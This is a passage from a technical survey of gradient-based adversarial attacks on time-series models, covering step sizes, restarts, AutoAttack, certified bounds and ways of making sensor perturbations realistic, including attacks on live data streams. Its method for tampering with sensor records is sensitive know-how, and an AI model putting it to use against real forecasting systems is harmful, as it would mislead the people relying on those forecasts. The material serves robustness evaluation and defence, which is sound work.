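| Transformers | SegRNN | 6.5% | 4.7% | 0.72 |
| Transformers | TimesNet | 7.0% | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| Transformers | iTransformer | 4.5% | 3.4% | 0.76 |
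| Consumption | FreTS | 8.8% | 6.4% | 0.73 |
| Consumption | SegRNN | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.74 |
| Consumption | TimesNet | 6.9% | 4.1% | 0.59 |
| Consumption | iTransformer | 5.8% | 5.2% | 0.90 |

Nine of the eleven ratios lie between 0.71 and 0.76. The traffic data fit best and come closest to meeting the assumption of constant signs. On these data, FGSM, BIM and the momentum variant of BIM give identical errors for all four models, as expected if every slope keeps its sign and the reach is $\epsilon$. Such exact ties are a little surprising for nonlinear networks. A single step of 0.1 would also produce them, but the prediction for PGD would still be 0.75.

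The code used by Su and colleagues probably doesn't follow their printed momentum formula. Under that formula, the first step would have no effect, so the reach would be 0.09 instead of 0.10 and the momentum attack would raise the error about a tenth less than BIM does. The reported results for the two attacks are the same.

Ratios slightly below 0.75 are expected with squared error, because part of the rise in error is proportional to the shift in the forecast and part is proportional to the square of that shift. Cutting the shift to 0.75 of its size cuts the second part to 0.56, so the ratio should lie between 0.56 and 0.75, and closer to 0.56 when the attack does a lot of damage. The attacks in the table were adapted so that overlapping windows share one perturbation. A further experiment by Su and colleagues without that restriction is consistent with this range: BIM raised TimesNet's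 squared error on the traffic data by 85.88% and PGD raised it by 59.57%, a ratio of 0.69.

The prediction fails for iTransformer on electricity consumption, where the ratio is 0.90. FGSM raised the error by 8.7% and BIM by only 5.8%, so some of the slopes must have changed sign.

The SegRNN result on the traffic data is harder to explain, because PGD appears to improve the model's forecasts. So does an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which uses no gradients. The Bayesian attack lowered SegRNN's error by 3.8% but changed the other three models' errors on the same data by less than 0.5%. Perhaps SegRNN's clean and attacked errors came from slightly different evaluations. If its true clean error was the same as its error under the Bayesian attack, then BIM raised the error by 0.028 and PGD by 0.020, a ratio of 0.71. This is a guess that the published figures can't confirm.

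BIM beats PGD in all twelve comparisons, although Su and colleagues describe PGD as the stronger attack. The step size explains most of the difference. Doubling $\alpha$ to 0.02 would take no more computation, and on the traffic data it should make PGD about as effective as BIM.

PGD was also weaker than BIM in transfer attacks. When Su and colleagues computed perturbations on one model and applied them to the other three, PGD's average effect was 0.74 times BIM's on the transformer data and 0.73 times BIM's on the electricity consumption data.

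### Steps that are too large

Large steps let the attack reach the bounds in few iterations but make it coarse. With $\alpha = \epsilon$, BIM can place a reading only at its clean value or at one of the two bounds. If a reading is at $+\epsilon$ and the loss gradient with respect to it turns negative, the next step returns it to its clean value. With $\alpha = 2\epsilon$, the same reversal takes it to the opposite bound.

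The single reading that FGSM overshot shows how much the step size can matter. Perturbing it by $\delta$ changes the loss by $0.8\delta - 5\delta^2$, which peaks at $\delta = 0.08$. With a budget and step size of 0.1, BIM moves the reading to $\delta = 0.1$, where the slope is −0.2, then back to 0, then to 0.1 again. The loss is 0.03 higher after an odd number of steps, but after an even number the reading is back at its clean value and the loss is unchanged.

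The last perturbation may not have the highest loss, so the attacker can store the perturbation with the highest loss so far and return that one instead. The attack already computes the loss at every step, so the only extra computation is a forward pass to check the final point. With this change and $\alpha = \epsilon$, BIM never returns a perturbation with a lower loss than FGSM's, because its first step produces the FGSM perturbation.

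Tariq and colleagues use coarse steps, each as large as the budget, which give far more reach than PGD needs. With the same 40 steps, a step size of 0.00625 would still give a reach of $2.5\epsilon$ and let readings settle much closer to a peak.

### When FGSM seems to beat the iterative attacks

Galib and Bashyal concluded that FGSM is a much stronger attack than BIM or PGD. They tested seven kinds of network, including LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and convolutional networks, on five forecasting tasks and one classification task. The classifier used brain-wave recordings from a headset to tell whether a person's eyes were open or closed. These are three of their results, with forecasting error as the root mean squared error:

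| Task and network | Measure | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye state, LSTM | Accuracy | 82.46% | 58.54% | 72.83% | 62.43% |
| Power consumption, LSTM | Error | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Temperature, GRU | Error | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

On the eye-state data, FGSM did more damage than BIM to all seven networks and more than PGD to five of them.

The iterative attacks must have had worse settings, smaller budgets or both. The task has only two classes, so a higher loss on a window never turns a wrong answer into a right one. At equal budgets, BIM with $\alpha = \epsilon$ would match or beat FGSM on every window if it kept its best step, because its first step is the FGSM step.

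BIM and FGSM both start from the original input, so this starting point limits BIM's perturbation only if its steps are too few or too small. Galib and Bashyal suggest instead that BIM can't perturb the data much because it starts there.

Unequal budgets are a more likely cause. In the paper, $\epsilon$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, and the settings varied with the attack and the model. On power consumption, the error under BIM was 32% to 42% of the error under FGSM for all seven networks. The clean errors are small, so the error under attack mostly measures how far the forecast moved. We would expect a ratio near one third if FGSM could move readings by 0.3 and BIM by only 0.1, either because BIM had a smaller $\epsilon$ or because its steps added up to only 0.1.

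The step size may also be part of the reason BIM did so little damage on the eye-state data. Galib and Bashyal used steps of 0.1 to 0.2, so $\alpha$ was at least a third of the budget and possibly twice the budget. A step could then have moved readings back to their clean values or across to the wrong bound, but the paper doesn't report enough to check.

The pattern is different for temperature and wind speed. FGSM and BIM gave the same error for every network, while PGD's error averaged 76% of BIM's on temperature and 80% on wind speed. These ratios are rough because the errors have only two decimals, but they are close to the three-quarters result for a reach of $\epsilon$. With steps of at least 0.1 and a budget of at most 0.3, a reach of $\epsilon$ would take at most three steps. Galib and Bashyal used five steps in their adversarial training. Five steps in the attacks would have given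 a reach of at least $1.67\epsilon$, so PGD's displacement should have been at least 97% of BIM's. The short-reach explanation remains unproven without the number of steps used in the attacks.

*GENADA* reports a similar reversal in one of its nine combinations of data set and model. Against an LSTM that classifies household power use, FGSM changed 36.1% of predictions and ten-step BIM changed 11.3%. BIM changed more predictions than FGSM in the other eight combinations, in one case 98.9% compared with 6.4%. The paper allows a tenfold range of step sizes and doesn't report which one produced these figures, so an unsuitable step size may again be the cause, but this is unproven.

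### Shrinking and random steps

Large fixed steps move across the perturbation budget quickly but can't settle near a peak in the loss, while small ones can settle but need many iterations to get there. Auto-PGD, an attack by Croce and Hein, starts with large steps and shrinks them. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) describe its step-size rule in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* and use it in their own attack.

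The first step size is $2\epsilon$, enough to take any reading from one bound to the other. At preset checkpoints during a run of 100 steps, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

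Five halvings reduce the step from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/16$. Auto-PGD also adds momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The user still has to choose the number of steps, but not $\alpha$.

Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) use a random step size in *WITCHcraft*. At every iteration, each entry of the input gets its own step, drawn uniformly between 0 and $2a$, so the average is $a$. A reading that would alternate between two values under a fixed step therefore takes a different value each time. The attack is otherwise the same as PGD, except that it stops as soon as the classifier makes an error, a natural stopping point that attacks on forecasters lack.

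They compared the two methods on image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Images | Steps | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy with random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

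The gains from random steps are about one percentage point or less, and on CIFAR-10 the gain almost vanishes at 100 iterations. Random steps therefore seem most useful on that data when the attacker can run only a few iterations. They made no difference when the average step was very small.

Chiang and colleagues also varied the step size of ordinary PGD and found better values than the one Mądry and colleagues had used. In 40-step attacks on CIFAR-10, the best overall result came from randomly drawn step sizes averaging 3, apparently on the 0–255 pixel scale. The budget was about 8 on that scale, so the average reach was 15 times the budget. The rule $\alpha = 2.5\epsilon/K$ would have given a step size of 0.5. A reach of $2\epsilon$ or $2.5\epsilon$ is a sensible minimum for PGD, but the best step size can be several times larger than that implies.

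Random step sizes also make the total distance a reading can move random. Suppose a sensor attack takes 20 steps of random size, averaging $2.5\epsilon/20$ each. The total possible movement averages $2.5\epsilon$, but it is less than $2\epsilon$ for about 6% of readings. This weakens the attack only slightly, because few of those readings start at one bound and need to move the full $2\epsilon$ to the other. If the average total were exactly $2\epsilon$, half the readings would be unable to move that far.

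Both sets of experiments used images. The arithmetic of reach applies equally to sensor windows, but the size of the gains may not.

### Checking for convergence

To check whether an attack has taken enough steps, a researcher can plot its loss against the number of steps and see where the curve levels off. Mądry and colleagues did this for 20 runs of PGD on individual images and found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. When they later ran PGD from 100,000 starting points per image, they continued each run until its loss stopped rising instead of fixing $K$ in advance.

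The plot should show the loss or the forecasting error, averaged over many windows. Accuracy is less informative because it changes only when a window's predicted class changes. An average can hide a minority of windows on which the attack is improving, so it helps to plot a high and a low percentile as well.

If $\alpha$ stays fixed while $K$ grows, the reach $K\alpha$ grows too, and the curve shows whether a longer reach helps. One long run gives the whole curve, because its first 50 steps are the same as a separate 50-step run. If $\alpha = \epsilon/K$, the reach stays at $\epsilon$, so the curve shows only whether finer steps help, and each value of $K$ needs its own run.

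The second kind of curve can be flat even when the attack falls short of its maximum. Under the rule $\alpha = \epsilon/K$, with constant signs and a nearly linear loss, PGD does about 75% of the possible damage whether it takes 1 step or 1,000. Su and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 15 and found that their own attack was close to its best after one. Because that step was full-size, the result shows that finer steps added little. It doesn't test whether the PGD baseline would have done better if its steps had covered a larger total distance.

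A practical check for a sensor model takes four steps:

1. Run PGD with $K = 20$ and $\alpha = 2.5\epsilon/K$, and record the loss at every step.
2. Continue to $K = 40$ with the same $\alpha$. If the loss keeps rising, the reach was too short or the run was too brief.
3. Halve $\alpha$ and run 80 steps, which keeps the reach at $5\epsilon$. If the loss is higher than in the second run, the steps were too coarse.
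4. Compare the loss with that of FGSM on every window. Wherever FGSM does better at the same budget, the iterative attack has missed a stronger perturbation.

This check is needed even with a standard setting. Chiang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD left the classifier with an accuracy of 47.04%, and 100 steps lowered it to 45.29%. The 20-step attack therefore made the model look 1.75 percentage points more robust than the 100-step attack did.

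A flat curve shows that an attack has stopped improving, but a different attack may still find a higher loss. Yamamura and colleagues plotted the success rate of Auto-PGD over 100 steps on one image classifier and found that it nearly leveled off early in the run. Their own attack uses the same step-size rule but chooses its direction from a combination of current and past gradients. Its success rate was still rising at the end of the run, and it found more adversarial images than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 models. The margins were small, at most about one percentage point on the 17 models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

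## Restarting from several random points

A single run of PGD may reach only a low peak in the loss because of where it started. Restarted PGD runs the attack from several random points and keeps the most harmful result for each window. Restarts matter most for models built to resist attacks, because an ordinary model often fails on the first run.

### The algorithm

With $R$ as the number of runs, the attack does the following for each window:

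1. Draw a random starting perturbation within the budget and run $K$ steps of PGD from it.
2. Compute the loss at the end of the run. If it is the highest so far for this window, store the perturbation.
3. Repeat until $R$ runs are complete, then return the stored perturbation.

For a classifier, a researcher can instead count the window as broken if any run causes an error, rather than checking only the run with the highest loss. The two rules can disagree when there are three or more classes. For example, after one run the classifier might give the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.35 and 0.25, while after a second run it gives the correct class 0.45 and another class 0.50. The first run has the higher loss, but only the second causes an error. The any-error rule is therefore the right one for measuring accuracy. Forecasting models don't predict classes, so only the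 highest-loss rule applies to them.

Not every run has to start from a random point. Yamamura and colleagues started the first of their five runs at the centre of the allowed range, which is the clean image unless the pixel limits cut off part of the range. Starting one run from the clean window ensures that restarted PGD does at least as much damage as BIM with the same settings.

### Why an average measures something else

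Here are three runs on four windows:

| Window | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| B | Broken | Held | Held | Broken |
| C | Held | Broken | Held | Broken |
| D | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The runs succeed on 42% of windows on average and the best single run on 50%, but an attacker who picks the best perturbation for each window succeeds on 75%. Averaging over more runs gives a more precise estimate of what one run achieves but doesn't make the attack stronger. For a forecaster, the researcher should likewise take the highest error across runs for each window, then average over windows.

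*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) compares image models that use standard attention with models that subtract one attention map from another. Its main results average the attack success rate over several runs. When PGD was run from three random starts per image instead, success rates rose, but the comparison between the two designs came out the same way.

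Ahmed made a similar check on the software that steers robots, with five starts of 10 steps each. The share of robots that reached their goals fell by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with a single start, and the ranking of the three versions did not change:

| Version | $\epsilon = 0.20$ | $\epsilon = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| First defence | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Second defence | 82.5% | 75.8% |

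Ahmed says the second defence's lead over the undefended version is an order of magnitude larger than the effect of restarts. That is an exaggeration at $\epsilon = 0.20$, where the lead is 10 points. The two defences differ by 3.3 points at that budget, or four robots out of 120, which is too few to rank them. The paper also reports the minimum success rate across restarts, which may mean the lowest of five complete runs. In the example above, that would be the 50% figure, not the 75%.

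### What twenty runs can add

If one run breaks a window with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $R$ independent runs breaks it is

$$1 - (1-p)^R.$$

If each run succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, at least one of twenty runs succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%. Twenty failed runs are weak evidence that a window is robust, because $p$ could still be as high as about 0.14 at the 95% confidence level.

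The formula applies to one window at a time, because $p$ differs between windows. Suppose a single run breaks 5% of all windows. If every window has the same 5% chance, twenty runs break 64% of them. If instead 5% of the windows break every time and the rest never do, twenty runs still break only 5%. The runs are then not independent across the data set, because they all break the same windows. A second run distinguishes these extremes, because it breaks another 4.75% of the windows in the first case and none in the second.

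An attack with $R$ runs of $K$ steps needs $R \times K$ gradients per window, so twenty runs of 40 steps need 800. Runs from different starts can proceed in parallel, unlike the steps within a run, so on large enough hardware restarts add computation but little delay. Against a classifier, though not a forecaster, later runs can also skip windows that an earlier run has broken. On one model, a single run took Yamamura and colleagues almost 7 minutes and five runs took 22, which is 3.3 times as long instead of 5. Skipping would explain most of the difference, because the first run broke 49% of the images.

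### When the starting point matters

If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, each component of the gradient $g$ keeps its sign, so every run that can move far enough ends at the same perturbation, $\epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g)$, wherever it starts.

Restarts also help little when the reach is too short. On a phone window with equal slopes and a reach of $\epsilon$, the best of twenty runs would move readings by about $0.77\epsilon$ on average, barely more than the $0.75\epsilon$ of a single run. Larger steps would move them further without extra gradient computations.

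Restarts help when the loss has several peaks. In the earlier example of a single reading with two peaks, PGD started on the side of the higher peak in 40% of runs. At least one of five runs would reach that peak with probability $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$.

Restarts can also help when the loss is flat in places. If the gradient is exactly zero around one starting point, that run never moves, but another may start where the gradient is usable. If the gradient is zero or misleading everywhere within the perturbation budget, more restarts won't help, and the attacker has to change the loss or compute the gradient differently.

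### Models that resist attacks

Adversarial training is a defence that trains a model on attacked inputs. At each training step, the developer runs an attack on the current model and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the result:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, used a 10-step attack in training and a 20-step attack in testing, with a budget of 8/255. Under attack, the accuracy of their normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 96.0% to 0.0%, so restarts could not lower it further. The accuracy of an adversarially trained one fell from 87.3% to 45.8%. A second run can lower accuracy further only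 on images that the classifier still labels correctly after the first.

Some defences make the attack fail without making the model much more robust. This is called gradient masking. Harmful perturbations still exist within the budget, but the gradients no longer lead to them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *ME-Net* how it arises in defences that process the input before the model reads it. The processing may have no derivative, as with rounding, or its derivative may be useless. The BPDA attack avoids this problem by keeping the real processing in the forward pass and using a differentiable approximation in the backward pass.

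A model that adds new noise at every pass needs a different remedy, because a single gradient reflects only one draw of the noise. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested their own randomised image classifier this way in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*. Its accuracy was 54.0% under the standard attack and 54.6% when they averaged over 100 draws, so noisy gradients had not been protecting it. Attacks without access to the gradients also did less damage than white-box attacks, whereas the opposite result would have been a sign of gradient masking.

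The any-error rule also overstates attack success on randomised models. If a model misclassifies a clean window 2% of the time by chance, twenty tries produce at least one error with probability 0.33, even with no attack. The researcher should choose one perturbation per window and then measure the model's error rate on it using new random draws.

### What restarts did to image models

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, testing with many steps was standard in 2019, but testing with restarts was not. They trained a classifier adversarially on a large set of shrunken photographs and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under the 20-step attack and 57.2% under 100 steps without restarts. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

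The 1,000 images may have been slightly harder or easier than the full test set. Sampling alone could shift the figure by about 3 points in either direction, so the effect of the restarts could be well above or below the 4.3 points observed. The pre-trained model still scored 7.1 points higher than the one without pre-training, which had faced only the weaker attack.

Later tests with only a few restarts showed much smaller effects. Yamamura and colleagues raised the number of Auto-PGD runs from one to five on 64 defended models, and the success rate rose by less than one percentage point on each. The two results are compatible. If one run has a 0.2% chance of succeeding on an image, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 1% with five runs and 86% with a thousand.

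Changing the search direction often worked better than restarting. Yamamura and colleagues' attack combines current and past gradients, and a single run matched or beat five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of the models. On one model, five runs of Auto-PGD raised the success rate from 48.7% to 49.7%, while one run of their attack reached 53.4%. Auto-PGD almost always moved toward the same wrong class throughout a run, switching on only 1.4% of images, compared with 42.5% for their attack. When their attack succeeded on an image where Auto-PGD failed, it had nearly always ended at a different class. Repeated runs with the same loss and search direction may therefore keep moving toward the same class, even from different random starts.

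### More runs or longer runs

A researcher with 1,000 gradients per window can spend them on one run of 1,000 steps or ten runs of 100. Addepalli and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, using their own classifier and one trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a form of adversarial training that also disturbs the weights:

| Model | 100 steps, one run | 1,000 steps, one run | 100 steps, ten runs |
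|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 53.92% | 53.87% | 53.92% |
| Their own | 54.61% | 54.55% | 54.57% |

Ten times the computation lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points, regardless of how it was divided between steps and restarts. A run of 100 steps had already found nearly everything this attack could find on these models, so the comparison doesn't favour either.

Whether several short runs do better than one long run depends on how often a short run succeeds. If one long run succeeds on a window half the time, ten runs of a tenth of the length do better only if each succeeds with probability above $1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.067$. Short runs easily exceed this threshold if the loss levels off early. They fall below it if they stop before the loss peaks, or if the researcher cuts the number of steps without enlarging each step, which limits how far the run can move from its start. It therefore makes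 sense to find the number of steps at which the loss levels off, and to use any remaining gradient computations for new starts.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) offers a way to decide this separately for each input. With a fixed step size, PGD often falls into a cycle, like the reading that alternated between 0.06 and 0.09 under BIM. Once a perturbation recurs exactly, a deterministic model gives the same gradient and the rest of the run repeats. The attacker can stop there or use the remaining steps to search from a new random start. The paper finds that restarting this way makes the attack stronger for the same number of iterations, although it describes the gain from random restarts as marginal.

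### Few time-series studies use restarts

Published attacks on time series seldom include restarts, and no study appears to report $R$, $K$ and the effect of restarting on sensor windows. Tariq and colleagues mention restarts but don't give a number in the main text. Zhang and colleagues describe PGD with only the ordinary update rule. The attack model in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) uses a stopping rule instead, ending the run when a detection statistic passes its threshold so that the attack stays hidden.

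*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) tries 100, 200 and 300 iterations with five step sizes from 0.001 to 1.0, and uses validation data to choose one of the 15 combinations. This guards against a badly chosen step size but doesn't replace restarts, because every test window gets the same setting. Keeping the best of the 15 results for each window would be closer to worst-case selection.

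### Was a benchmark's attack strong enough?

Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, compared defences on the UCR archive, a collection of 128 univariate data sets. One defence, Average Defence, averages the outputs of six networks. Five of them alter the series before reading it, four by random changes such as added noise or zeroed readings, and one by smoothing. Han reports these accuracies for InceptionTime, a convolutional network:

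| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Average Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| C&W | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 58.1% |

The C&W attack balances the size of the perturbation against the attack's success, while SWAP is designed to make the second most likely class overtake the first by a small margin.

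Han's iterative attacks took 1,000 steps of 0.0005, enough to cover the budget of 0.1 five times. The weak part was the starting points, which Han drew from within ±0.001 of the clean series, only 1% of the budget. Han mentions no restarts. PGD with such a start is almost the same attack as BIM, yet adversarial training scored 3.9 points lower under PGD, and the ranking of the two defences reversed. Han's description doesn't explain these differences. If tiny changes in the starting point caused them, a few restarts would probably lower the scores further.

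PGD missed some errors that SWAP found. Han held all perturbations within ±0.1, and SWAP cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 50.9%, compared with 53.8% for PGD. The network's worst-case accuracy is therefore at least 2.9 points below its PGD score.

The randomness in Average Defence is a further concern. Han writes that a related defence, which picks one of the alterations at random on every pass, uses randomness to "disrupt the tracking of gradients". This is close to describing gradient masking. Han doesn't mention averaging gradients over several draws in the attack settings, and all six attacks in the study are white-box, so the study doesn't use transfer attacks to check for masking.

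Average Defence may still be better than adversarial training. Its lowest accuracy across the six attacks is 54.3%, compared with 50.9% for adversarial training, and it needed less than a third of the training time. But the attacks probably overestimate its robustness more. A fairer test would start PGD from random points anywhere in the budget, use ten or more restarts, average each gradient over about twenty random draws and score the result on new draws. With ten restarts of 100 steps each, this takes 20,000 gradients per series instead of 1,000.

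### AutoAttack and certified bounds

AutoAttack applies worst-case selection to different methods as well as different starts. Takahashi and colleagues list its four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on the differences between the class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this loss, so very confident outputs can't flatten it.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
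- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and can therefore succeed where they are masked.

An input counts as robust under AutoAttack only if it survives all four of its attacks. The package was built for image classifiers, so it must be adapted for sensor data. Square Attack alters square patches of pixels, and the second Auto-PGD loss divides by a gap involving the third-highest class score, which a two-class model doesn't have. *Stop Walking in Circles!* reports that PGD with a fixed step size often beat Auto-PGD on newer image models when neither had been tuned.

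An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certified bound gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation up to a given size can change the output. If the model still classifies 60% of windows correctly under attack and a certificate covers 35%, its true robust accuracy at that perturbation size is between 35% and 60%.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, build such a certificate for anomaly detectors with randomised smoothing. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a window many times, compute the anomaly score each time and use a percentile of these scores as the new score. A perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $r$ can move the $p$-th percentile no lower than the clean window's percentile at

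$$\underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the median score, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$. Then $\underline{p} = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31$. If the 31st percentile of the noisy scores is above the alarm threshold, no perturbation of that size can hide the anomaly. The percentiles come from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, 99.9% in their experiments.

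For gradient-sign attacks, this guarantee is small. Changing all 768 readings of a phone window by $\epsilon$ gives an L2 norm of $27.7\epsilon$, so $r = 0.25$ covers every attack only up to $\epsilon \approx 0.009$. At a budget of 0.1, there would be a wide gap between what attacks can break and what this certificate can prove.

Liu and colleagues also convert the guarantee to dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one series stretch or shift in time to match another. Their formula gives a converted guarantee of zero unless $r$ exceeds a total that grows with the differences between nearby readings. If those differences were 0.01 throughout the phone window, the total would be 0.277, so the converted guarantee for $r = 0.25$ would be zero.

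A certificate from smoothing covers only the smoothed model. Smoothing can also greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. When Ahmed applied it to the robot-steering software, success without any attack dropped to about 65%, from over 95% for the best versions.

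## Making the perturbation possible for real sensors

The attacks described so far can change every reading in a window by up to $\epsilon$, independently of other readings and windows. Someone tampering with real sensors has less freedom because one reading belongs to several windows, later readings don't exist yet, some sensors are out of reach, and a strange-looking signal may set off an alarm.

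A condition that only removes perturbations from the allowed set can't increase the maximum damage, so a model that withstands every perturbation in the full set also withstands every one in the smaller set. But some conditions also allow perturbations that the original budget ruled out, and a model that looked robust under that budget may fail under the new condition.

### One reading in many windows

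When 96-step windows slide by one step, a reading from the middle of the recording appears in 96 inputs. FGSM computes a separate gradient for each input, so it may raise the same reading in one input and lower it in the next. Su and colleagues object that nobody could tamper with the data this way, because each reading has only one value in the historical record.

Suppose a reading appears in five windows and $\epsilon = 0.1$:

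| Window | Slope for the shared reading | Change by a separate attack | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

Separate attacks raise the total loss by 0.14. If the reading must change by the same amount everywhere, only the sum of the slopes matters. That sum is 0.2, so the best change is +0.1, which raises the total loss by 0.02. Picking one of the five separate changes at random is worse, because three of them are negative. On average, the reading then falls by 0.02 and the total loss falls by 0.004.

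Su and colleagues replace the separate perturbations with a single series of changes $p$ that covers the whole recording. Each iteration of their method works as follows:

1. Add the current $p$ to the recording and cut the result into windows.
2. Compute the input gradient for every window.
3. For each reading, add up its slopes from all the windows that contain it.
4. Move the reading one step in the direction of the sign of that sum.
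5. Clip the total change to the budget, which is 10% of the reading's value.

With $\mathcal{L}_n$ for the loss on window $n$, steps 3 to 5 are

$$G_{d,t} = \sum_{n \text{ containing } t} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_n}{\partial x_{d,t}}, \qquad p_{d,t} \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(p_{d,t} + \alpha_{d,t} \cdot \operatorname{sign}(G_{d,t})\big).$$

The sum $G$ is the gradient of the total loss with respect to the recording, so this is BIM applied to the whole recording at once. Like ordinary BIM, it needs one gradient per window in each iteration. The full version, MI-TGAM, adds momentum.

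Su and colleagues also describe a single-step version and estimate that it needs $L$ gradients per window, because it handles each time step separately. But one backward pass per window is enough, because the single step uses only gradients at the clean recording, and one pass computes these for all time steps.

They measured the cost of consistency on the traffic data with TimesNet. For the older attacks, they met the condition by picking one of the conflicting values at random for each time step. The figures are rises in squared error:

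| Attack | Separate changes in each window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.88% | 3.8% |
| Wu and colleagues' FGSM with absolute error | 103.66% | 3.2% |
| Jiao and colleagues' directional attack | 105.25% | 1.2% |
| MI-TGAM | – | 15.5% |

MI-TGAM does about 18% as much damage as FGSM with separate changes for each window, and four times as much as FGSM with random picks. The ranking of the three older attacks also reverses when each window can't have its own changes, with the directional attack going from strongest to weakest.

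The random picks are a weak baseline because, in a typical window, only about one time step in 96 keeps the change computed for that window. A fairer version of FGSM would sum the gradients first, making it identical to one-step MI-TGAM. Since MI-TGAM was close to its best after one step on the transformer data, most of its advantage there comes from summing the gradients rather than from repetition or momentum.

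The advantage varied across the data sets. Averaged over the four models, MI-TGAM raised the error by 10.9% on the transformer data, compared with 6.1% for FGSM with random picks. The increases were 25.7% and 8.0% on electricity consumption, and 9.5% and 3.1% on traffic.

The large effect of separate changes was also specific to the model under attack. When Su and colleagues applied the separate perturbations that FGSM computed for TimesNet to FreTS and iTransformer, the error rose by only 1.49% and 2.04%, respectively. MI-TGAM's perturbations raised it by 2.18% on FreTS and 3.12% on iTransformer.

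Requiring a reading to change by the same amount in every window that contains it leaves fewer allowed perturbations, and how much this weakens the attack depends on how much the windows overlap. In the phone data, most readings appear in two windows. If a reading's two slopes are equal in size and their signs are unrelated, the changes conflict for half the readings and the attack loses half its predicted gain. If each reading appears in 96 windows, the same assumptions leave only about 8% of the gain. Slopes in neighbouring windows usually agree in sign more often than these assumptions imply. Results from changing each window separately are valid for an attacker who can rewrite the model's input every time it runs, but they overstate what someone could do by altering the sensor or its log.

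### Attacking while the data arrive

MI-TGAM needs the whole recording in advance. The last window that contains a given reading starts at that reading. If windows and forecasts are each 96 steps long, the last value to be predicted from that window comes 191 steps after the reading. On hourly data, the attacker would need to know almost eight days of future readings, so the method works only on stored data.

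A live attacker can change only the newest reading in each channel. The steps are:

1. Take the window as the model will receive it, including any changes already made to earlier readings.
2. Compute the gradient, using an objective that doesn't need the future outcome, such as raising the forecast.
3. Discard every slope except those for the newest time step.
4. Change those readings and send them.

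In a phone window, this lets the attacker change only 6 of the 768 readings at any moment. The older readings still carry perturbations the attacker chose for earlier windows. Zhang and colleagues found that the readings nearest the forecast usually have the largest slopes, which suggests that the newest readings are among the most useful to control. But a live attacker has fewer choices and has to make each one without knowing how it will affect later windows.

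*INTARG* is designed for live household electricity forecasts and uses the width of the forecaster's prediction interval to choose when to attack. A buffer drops the oldest reading whenever a new one arrives. For an attack rate of 10%, the attacker acts only if the current interval is among the widest 10% of recent ones. The description doesn't specify whether earlier readings in the window stay unchanged, so the attack may break the rule against changing the past.

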